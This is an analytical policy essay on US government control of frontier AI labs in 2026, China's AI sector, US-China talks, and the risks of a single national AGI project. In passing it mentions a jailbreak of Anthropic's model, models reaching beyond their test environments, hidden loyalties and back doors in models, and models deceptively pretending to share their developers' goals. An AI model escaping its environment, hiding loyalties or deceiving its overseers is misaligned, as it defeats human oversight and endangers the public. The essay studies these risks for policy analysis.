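On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use it. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

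Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down.

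At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The department had used the same instrument to stop Nvidia's chip sales in 2022. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including those it employed, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

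Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The letter gave no technical details, and Anthropic had to work out from conversations with officials that the jailbreak had prompted the letter.

Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. So the company shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Older Claude models stayed available.

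#### Was there an emergency?

The public evidence for one looks thin. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending a computer system.

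A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access. Some outsiders also blamed Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who argued that a company can't keep describing its product as a weapon and then expect governments to disagree.

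The decision was hurried. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed it and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

#### The staged return

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

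By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for these two models and future ones. Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, which is why the law firm Spencer Fane titled its 2026 piece *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

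Anthropic also made broader promises to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, put its own technical staff alongside the government's testers, and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. This is close to what Cheng and Katzke meant by soft nationalisation, because officials got access, staff time and compute without buying any shares.

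For 18 days, the US government decided who could use a frontier model, far more control than it had exercised over any lab before. But it didn't tell Anthropic what to train or take the weights, and the number of projects stayed the same. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the company's best models, an odd choice if the aim was to reach AGI before China.

### OpenAI's next release

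What happened to OpenAI suggests that the June order was not a special case arising from the administration's months-long feud with Anthropic.

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month. In late June two White House offices asked the company to release it only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

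OpenAI complied but objected publicly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this sort of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

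When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." That was correct under the 2 June order. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market in a day, and another official had told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the Anthropic order called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

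That description seems fair for the summer of 2026, but a licensing system based on fear is less stable than one based on a statute, because it lasts only while companies believe the government would send another letter. It also works on one lab at a time, so it gives officials a reason to watch several projects closely but doesn't help them combine those projects.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

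In the autumn the administration turned to joint promises with companies. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as four layers of checks on frontier models. A company monitors a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

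The companies also agreed to stop their models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the accord doesn't put government officials inside the labs or give the government a veto over training. The accord therefore added little direct government control. But it gave officials a written standard to hold six companies to, and it mentions that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law.

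#### An intelligence chief in charge

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic.

Choosing Clayton probably makes it somewhat more likely that the military or an intelligence agency would run any future government project. It also means that the person coordinating policy on the labs has access to the government's secret information about Chinese spying, which could help companies that have struggled to protect their weights.

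So far, though, the Force has mostly asked questions. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in the middle of February 2027. The Force's first decision was to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects:

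- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and research with both peaceful and military uses
- control of AI models and accountability for them

None of this is a plan to build AGI, but a task force that already brings intelligence, defence and science officials together could oversee such a project if the president later wanted one. Vannevar Bush's research committee also began, in 1940, as a way to coordinate other people's work.

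#### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until the Force met the six companies in early December. The White House published the schedule on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes it. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

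The commitments are still voluntary, and the companies haven't agreed on when the auditors must finish. A company could meet every December deadline by hiring people and publishing a plan. But the schedule came out only about two months after the signing, and all six companies accepted it.

### Telling the government first

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government before telling the public. They didn't name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public.

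The government seems to have acted on the warning. The news site The Record reported that on 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move to newer encryption faster. The US government had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was real.

In the 1970s the NSA tried hard to get this kind of advance notice from academic cryptographers, many of whom resented the pressure. In 2026 two private companies gave such notice without any public order to do so. They had good reasons to, because a careless announcement could have helped criminals and foreign spies, and neither would have wanted another letter from Lutnick.

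This increased the government's influence, because it learned about a major security problem while it could still prepare. But the government relied on the companies to decide what to report and when. Two labs made such discoveries separately, so if the government had worked closely with only one, it would have missed the other's findings. Either a single project or a rule requiring every lab to report such findings would solve that problem.

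### Direction and speed

The number of American frontier projects didn't fall as a result of any of these steps. The table shows what happened to control.

| Date | Step | Binding on the labs? | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | National security memorandum | No | Voluntary tests of new models |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | No | More computing and more suppliers |
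| February and March 2026 | Blacklisting of Anthropic | Yes, but partly struck down | A warning to other labs, at the cost of a supplier |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on testing | No | Access to new models up to 30 days early |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, for 18 days | Power over who could use them, then lasting promises |
| June and July 2026 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Not formally | A say in the first customers |
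| September to December 2026 | Accord and its deadlines | No | Audits that the companies arrange |

Government control increased, but not steadily. The strongest measures were short-lived or ended up in court, while those that lasted were mostly voluntary. The voluntary measures probably influence companies more than they would have in 2025, because the companies have seen the government impose stronger ones.

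Almost all of this control also applies after a model has been trained. The government has influenced who may use a finished model, on what terms and after which tests. It hasn't decided when a lab may begin or end a training run, and it hasn't acquired a model that it can use however it likes. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition of a government-led project requires the government to do both, so by December 2026 the United States was still well short of one.

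The speed of the June order is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's view of how officials behave. Roosevelt took more than two years after receiving a frightening letter to commit to building a bomb. The Trump administration took about a day after Amazon's phone call to issue an order that pulled two models off the market, even though the reported jailbreak was far less alarming than a German bomb. If officials discovered that China had stolen a model, they might act just as fast. But in June they used a restriction that was already in the law and needed only one signature, and they couldn't have set up a joint project that way in a day.

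Officials also kept choosing arrangements with several companies. The Pentagon signed agreements with four labs in 2025 and turned to others when it fell out with Anthropic. The Energy Department brought rival labs into Genesis, the testing system is open to any developer, and the accord set the same promises for six companies. In June, Amazon and several other companies warned the government about a product Anthropic had just released. The government received that warning, and could drop a supplier, because it dealt with more than one company.

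## How do China's choices affect the outcome?

Public evidence suggests that China does not have a single AGI project and will not have one soon, though many people who argue for a single American project assume that it does or will. More companies are building advanced AI in China than in the United States, and they compete fiercely, although the Chinese government has more ways to direct them.

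### Who builds frontier AI in China

In the United States, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are really competing at the frontier, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). In China, dozens of companies make competitive models. They include giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that within the month reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

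*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism", which seems about right. The government lets companies compete but influences them through money, staff and chips.

China's state funding for AI is modest by American standards. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), a tenth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. Local governments also subsidise computing and electricity. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly sets targets for AI use by businesses and the public. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are interested in goals other than the frontier partly because of this policy and partly because of the constraints on their industry.

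The Chinese government also restricts some researchers' movements. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Cheng and Katzke list permission to travel among their levers, so on their scale China has gone further towards soft nationalisation than the United States.

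The United States and China both limit which chips Chinese companies can use. The most advanced Nvidia chip the United States will license for China is the H200, a second-tier model. Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips and told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200 and says this is because China is building its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind". But Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips.

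Chinese AI companies also have military links. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Z.ai for helping to modernise China's military, and the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies, which Tencent called a mistake. In June a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping the Chinese military and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. The records are good evidence that the military wants DeepSeek's models, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek is helping, since anyone can download those models. Military links also don't prove that China has a single project, just as the Pentagon's purchases from all the leading American labs it hasn't blacklisted don't prove that the US has one.

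### Could there be a hidden project?

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the Manhattan Project that journalists have found is an effort to make chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and China can't buy them. Huawei was coordinating a network of companies and state institutes, and people involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The conditions resemble those of 1942, because China needed something very expensive that no company there was going to produce alone. By contrast, a dozen Chinese companies are already making language models.

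China's government could have a secret AGI programme. But China is short of good chips, so a secret programme large enough to matter would probably have to take them from Chinese companies, which are visibly still training new models. This is evidence against such a programme but not proof, because it could also use smuggled chips or stolen weights.

The evidence that Chinese *companies* want AGI has become stronger since Lovely criticised the USCC in 2024. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. The claim that some Chinese companies are racing towards AGI is therefore fairly well supported, but it is still an assumption that the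 Chinese government has organised them into one programme.

### How one side could provoke the other

An American merger might make that assumption come true. The process could go like this:

1. The US government merges its leading labs, perhaps mainly to protect them from spies.
2. Chinese officials can't see inside the new project. They do know that prominent Americans have promised a decisive military advantage from AGI, so they plan for the possibility that the project is a bid for dominance.
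3. They spend more, merge their own labs, try harder to steal American models, or sabotage the American project.
4. American officials discover this and conclude that China was racing all along. They drop whatever restraint they had left, and Chinese officials see their fears confirmed.

Caution about a rival it can't observe is enough to lead a government to start an AGI project, even if no government wants dominance. The Americans were cautious about Germany in this way in 1942. Stalin's crash programme after Hiroshima shows that a rival may copy a project that succeeds.

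The third step is the doubtful one. American officials and advisers have invoked the Manhattan Project since 2024, but there is no public sign that this talk has led China to merge any labs. That may be because Chinese officials saw that the United States wasn't merging its own labs either.

A milder version of the feedback is easier to document. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, the Chinese government put more effort into making chips domestically, and Chinese companies looked for ways around the restrictions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the China specialist Chris McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent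 computing power.

### Would pooling compute widen the American lead?

Hadshar and Davidson argue that a bigger American lead could make the race less dangerous. With a year's lead, the United States could slow down when AI reached human level, spend some of that year on safety, and still be ahead, which it couldn't do with a lead of only a month. So a merger that speeds up American work by pooling chips might reduce the pressure to race later.

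Forethought argues that merging American AGI projects might not increase the US lead over China. China might be faster and more efficient at centralising its own projects, in which case the lead could shrink. An American merger might also provoke China to blockade Taiwan and cut off the supply of advanced chips.

Suppose that without a merger the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 44. Pooling chips would save the United States six months, but bureaucracy and lost ideas would add two. If China merged its labs, it would save eight months.

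| | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | Month 36 | Month 44 | 8 months |
| Only the United States merges | Month 32 | Month 44 | 12 months |
| Both merge | Month 32 | Month 36 | 4 months |
| Both merge, and sabotage costs the Americans 5 months | Month 37 | Month 36 | China leads by 1 month |

China could plausibly save more time than the United States by merging its AI labs, because its chips are spread across more companies. To illustrate with invented numbers, if compute quadruples every year, as in the earlier example, combining three equal labs saves about nine and a half months, and combining eight saves 18.

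China might not gain this much in practice. Its companies use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips, which are hard to combine in one training run. They also have far less computing power to pool than American companies do. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), cites an estimate that a leading American rival has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power.

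An American merger could also slow China down if the new project stopped selling access to its best models. Chinese labs allegedly send American models huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. Keeping the project's models secret would end this, but the project would lose its customers, and the effect on China would be limited because distillation replaces only part of the training process.

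A merger might also make the American government less willing to use its lead to pause development. If the president had merged the labs to beat China, announcing a pause just before reaching AGI would be awkward. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would make the race more intense.

### The threat of sabotage

The best-known argument that China would do more than speed up is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

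1. If one state gets superintelligence and controls it, it can overpower every other state.
2. If it gets superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger, including its rivals.
3. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop any state that seems close.
4. They can do so, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide.
5. Knowing this, states should hold back from a bid for dominance.

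*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state would probably begin with spying and then move to hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it might openly attack power supplies or data centres, and as a last resort use missiles. The paper argues that something like MAIM already exists, and proposes making it more stable, for instance by building data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify what happens in them.

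They use the argument against a Manhattan Project for AGI. A rival might tolerate private labs' large data centres because the labs have commercial reasons to build them. A government project in the desert would be easy to spot, and its purpose would be hard to mistake. It would also put the country's best chips and researchers in fewer places, making them easier to attack. But a rival's reason to interfere depends more on how close a country is to superintelligence than on how many projects it has. If Google were about to build superintelligence by itself, Chinese leaders would have much the same reason to interfere.

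Critics have attacked nearly every step. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the earlier forecasting study with Anderson-Samways, argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the warning signs are so unclear. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a rival might not notice that a lab has found a much better algorithm. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, worries that if AI takes over AI research, the last stretch to superintelligence could be very short. A state that wanted to prevent it would then have to act early, on weak evidence.

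Sabotage might not work for long either. A lab can keep copies of its weights and move training to another data centre, so a cyberattack may delay it by only weeks.

The most violent version of the threat is also hard to believe. Under nuclear deterrence, a state faces retaliation if it attacks first, but under MAIM it could be attacked just for training a model. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would probably start a war between nuclear powers. Researchers at RAND raised a similar objection soon after the paper appeared, and worried that taking the idea seriously could make such a war more likely.

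Hendrycks has replied that deterrence doesn't need perfect information, because a state may hold back if it thinks there's a decent chance of sabotage. He adds that cyberattacks are cheap enough to make the threat credible.

The critics seem right that MAIM wouldn't reliably prevent a race. But the warning to supporters of a single project still holds if there is a fair chance that Chinese intelligence would try to sabotage the training runs of a project it feared. That doesn't seem far-fetched after the intrusion at OpenAI in July 2026. Covert sabotage would also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary training failure, so American officials might blame China for a failed run that nobody sabotaged.

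### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the American lead in July 2026 ranged from two months to a year. They came in the weeks around the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The Chinese news site Guancha's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) quotes Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of a site that ranks models, who thought Chinese models were two or three months behind, down from six to nine. An unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead at six to twelve months, and McGuire estimated six to eight.

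American and British government testers found a larger gap in hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Hacking is one of the abilities that most worry security officials, so a general ranking may understate the gap that matters to them.

Other analysts measured the gap in performance instead of time. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

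American models then widened their lead again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. Huxiu reports that on 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January, the gap between the two countries' best models had been 4 points.

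Part of that change occurred because the test now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks, where Chinese models do worse. But the best American score also rose by 7 points in just over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

Based on publicly available models, a US lead over China of six to nine months is a reasonable guess for the end of 2026. The real lead could be quite different if companies' unreleased models are included. The estimates also changed by several months within half a year, so it would be very risky for a government to base a multiyear project on any one of them.

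#### Why any lead can support a merger

Advocates of a single project can use almost any of these estimates of the US lead over China. If the lead is small, they can argue that the United States should pool its labs' chips instead of having three labs do the same work. If the lead is large, they can argue that one secure project could protect it and use the extra time to work on safety.

Opponents of a single project can also argue their case whether the US lead over China is large or small. They can say that a large lead means there's no emergency, or that a small one makes a merger too risky, since six months of reorganisation could use up most of a lead of six to nine months.

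The size of the American lead also affects how China would respond. If Chinese companies are close behind, their government can hope to catch up by spending more or merging them. If they are far behind and the gap is growing, catching up that way looks hopeless, and theft or sabotage becomes more attractive. Recursive self-improvement could add to the temptation by widening the gap every month. A very large lead might therefore be safer for the United States only if China didn't believe the lead was about to become permanent.

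### The talks of 2026

The two governments could weaken this feedback by learning more about each other's intentions. The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

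On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side warn the other about AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China called them the AI Dialogue.

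Neither Trump nor Xi wanted to slow down, and both had rejected calls from the American tech industry to do so, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A week later, it still wasn't public who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

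Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that a human should always be involved in major military actions. Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

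Chinese officials may be more worried about losing control of AI than they used to be. In the week of the summit, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and it may not reflect a change in policy.

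The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked an American power company, a quick explanation from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as an act of war. An explanation from Beijing could also help if an American training run failed and officials suspected sabotage, provided they believed it.

The agreements between the United States and China don't limit how fast either country develops AI or how many chips it uses. A government could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still race to superintelligence. To reassure each other that they aren't racing, the two governments would have to let outsiders check large data centres and training runs. They would also need enough authority over their own companies to keep a promise not to race, and for the US government that means stronger powers than the voluntary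 arrangements of 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle their tariff truce.

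## Would one project be safer than several?

Separate labs might race each other until one of them loses control of an AI system. Merging them into a single government project would reduce the pressure to race, but it might give a few people more power than anyone has had before.

### Racing between American labs

Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI far more capable than people will do what people want. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Work on it takes time, staff and chips that a lab could otherwise use to make its models more capable, so a careful lab may fall behind a careless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that developers prepared to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first.

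Anthropic has acknowledged that competition could weaken its safeguards. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the company's October 2024 safety policy let it lower its own requirements if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. This rule is understandable for one company, but if every lab followed it, the least careful lab would set the standard for all of them. A single project could choose one set of limits without worrying that another American lab would ignore them.

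A merger could also allow more time for safety work. Suppose the leading American lab is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab. On its own, it can spend only a month on extra safety work before a rival overtakes it, whereas a merged project could spend up to seven. These numbers are illustrative, and China might speed up in response to a merger.

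Merging the labs wouldn't end all racing. Teams inside the project would compete for chips and credit, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects the organisation to favour people with the least cautious safety assessments unless there are strong safeguards.

Regulation could reduce the pressure without a merger, because a lab loses less by being careful if its rivals have to be careful too. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how such rules could develop in stages. Labs would begin by telling the government about planned frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval to start. A regulator could also decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release. The government could enforce these rules by refusing to let a company accumulate enough chips for a frontier run unless it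 accepted oversight.

The United States had nothing like this by December 2026, when even testing was voluntary. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing, but admit that good rules are hard to write for such a young field.

Competition can also make labs safer. Competing labs look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them. Commercial pressure works best on problems that customers can see. A business will soon stop paying for an AI that deletes its files, but it can't tell whether a well-behaved model has a hidden goal. This pressure is therefore weakest against the failures that would matter most in a superintelligent system.

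The racing argument for a merger is fairly strong if the alternative is separate labs regulated as lightly as they were in 2026, but much weaker if those labs would need permission to train models.

### How one project would concentrate power

Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because it would have far more power than any one of several labs, and they describe several ways it could gain that power.

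A merger would remove the outsiders best able to expose wrongdoing. Few people understand frontier models well enough to notice that a lab is misusing one, and many of them work for its competitors. Amazon's researchers, whose findings led to the government's order against Fable 5, had the skill to examine the model and didn't work for Anthropic. If there were only one project, most people with that skill would work for it.

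A single project would also give people outside it less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell better models sooner and more cheaply, but a project with no competitors could keep its best models for itself. The public would lose useful services, and the institutions meant to oversee the project would be at a disadvantage. For example, a congressional committee using an old model would struggle to check the work of an agency using a much better one.

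The project would probably also become closer to the White House. The president has limited time, so Hadshar and Davidson expect each project to be more integrated with the government when there are fewer projects. A single project could draw on the government's other resources, and the project and the government would not be very independent of each other.

A government is normally the last check on a company. If a private lab becomes dangerously powerful, the government can threaten to take it over. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that this check doesn't apply to a project the government itself leads. Other countries might still restrain the project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, but those are much more dangerous ways to settle a dispute.

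Finally, someone might build a hidden loyalty into the models, so that they seem to serve all their users but secretly favour their developers or some small group. Such a model might give officials slightly biased advice for years, or contain a back door that makes it obey one person. The loyalty would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts would be looking for it. Racing could also make it easier to hide at separate labs, since competition gives chief executives an excuse to skip checks.

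#### Could a small group seize the country?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how these kinds of power could lead to a coup. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI could do much of that work instead. The report identifies three things that would make a coup easier:

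- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders even when they're illegal.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Developers give a model secret instructions, and the armed forces then use it without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

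Either a president or a chief executive could exploit these conditions, so keeping the labs private doesn't remove the danger. A merger would mainly make exclusive access more likely, because nobody else in the country would have a comparable model. It would also bring the people who control that model closer to those who command the army. But a chief executive might also have exclusive access if one private lab pulled far ahead of the others, as Aschenbrenner fears.

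The report recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. A single project could adopt all these measures. Sharing would be easier with several labs, because more than one organisation would already have advanced AI.

#### Weighing power against loss of control

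Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, because of the risks from concentrated power. They hold this view loosely, but they are more confident that nobody should be *very* sure a merger would be good.

Their reasoning depends partly on putting the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field think. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship for even a modest reduction in racing. But that person would also have to believe that the project would slow down once it had no domestic competitors.

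### Would a national project slow down?

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They still oppose a US national project, because they expect it to race towards superintelligence to dominate other countries. They think such a race would be extremely dangerous whoever was in charge.

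They worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, because once AI was doing the research, the people in charge would have little time to notice problems. Those people might create a model with harmful goals without realising it, because a sufficiently advanced model could convincingly pretend to share their goals. Their good intentions wouldn't help much if nobody knew how to check what the model's goals were.

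Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of four possible futures as follows:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries slow each other through threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

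These ratings are the judgements of two people who already favour a halt. In the top two rows, a national project rates better than private labs on misuse, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. It rates no better on loss of control, although preventing that is one of the main reasons to merge.

They also list seven ways the project could fail. China might overtake it, terrorists might obtain dangerous capabilities, or the race might start a war. Progress might stall for lack of chips or ideas. The AI might escape control, or might work well but fail to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. Finally, somebody might use it to seize power, or leaders might be too afraid of abuse to use it at all.

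The project would have to avoid all seven risks to achieve its goals. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, and the risks were independent, it would have about a 48% chance of avoiding them all. The real risks aren't independent, and some, such as a shortage of chips, would just be disappointing. Still, a plan can look reasonable at every step and be more likely than not to fail overall.

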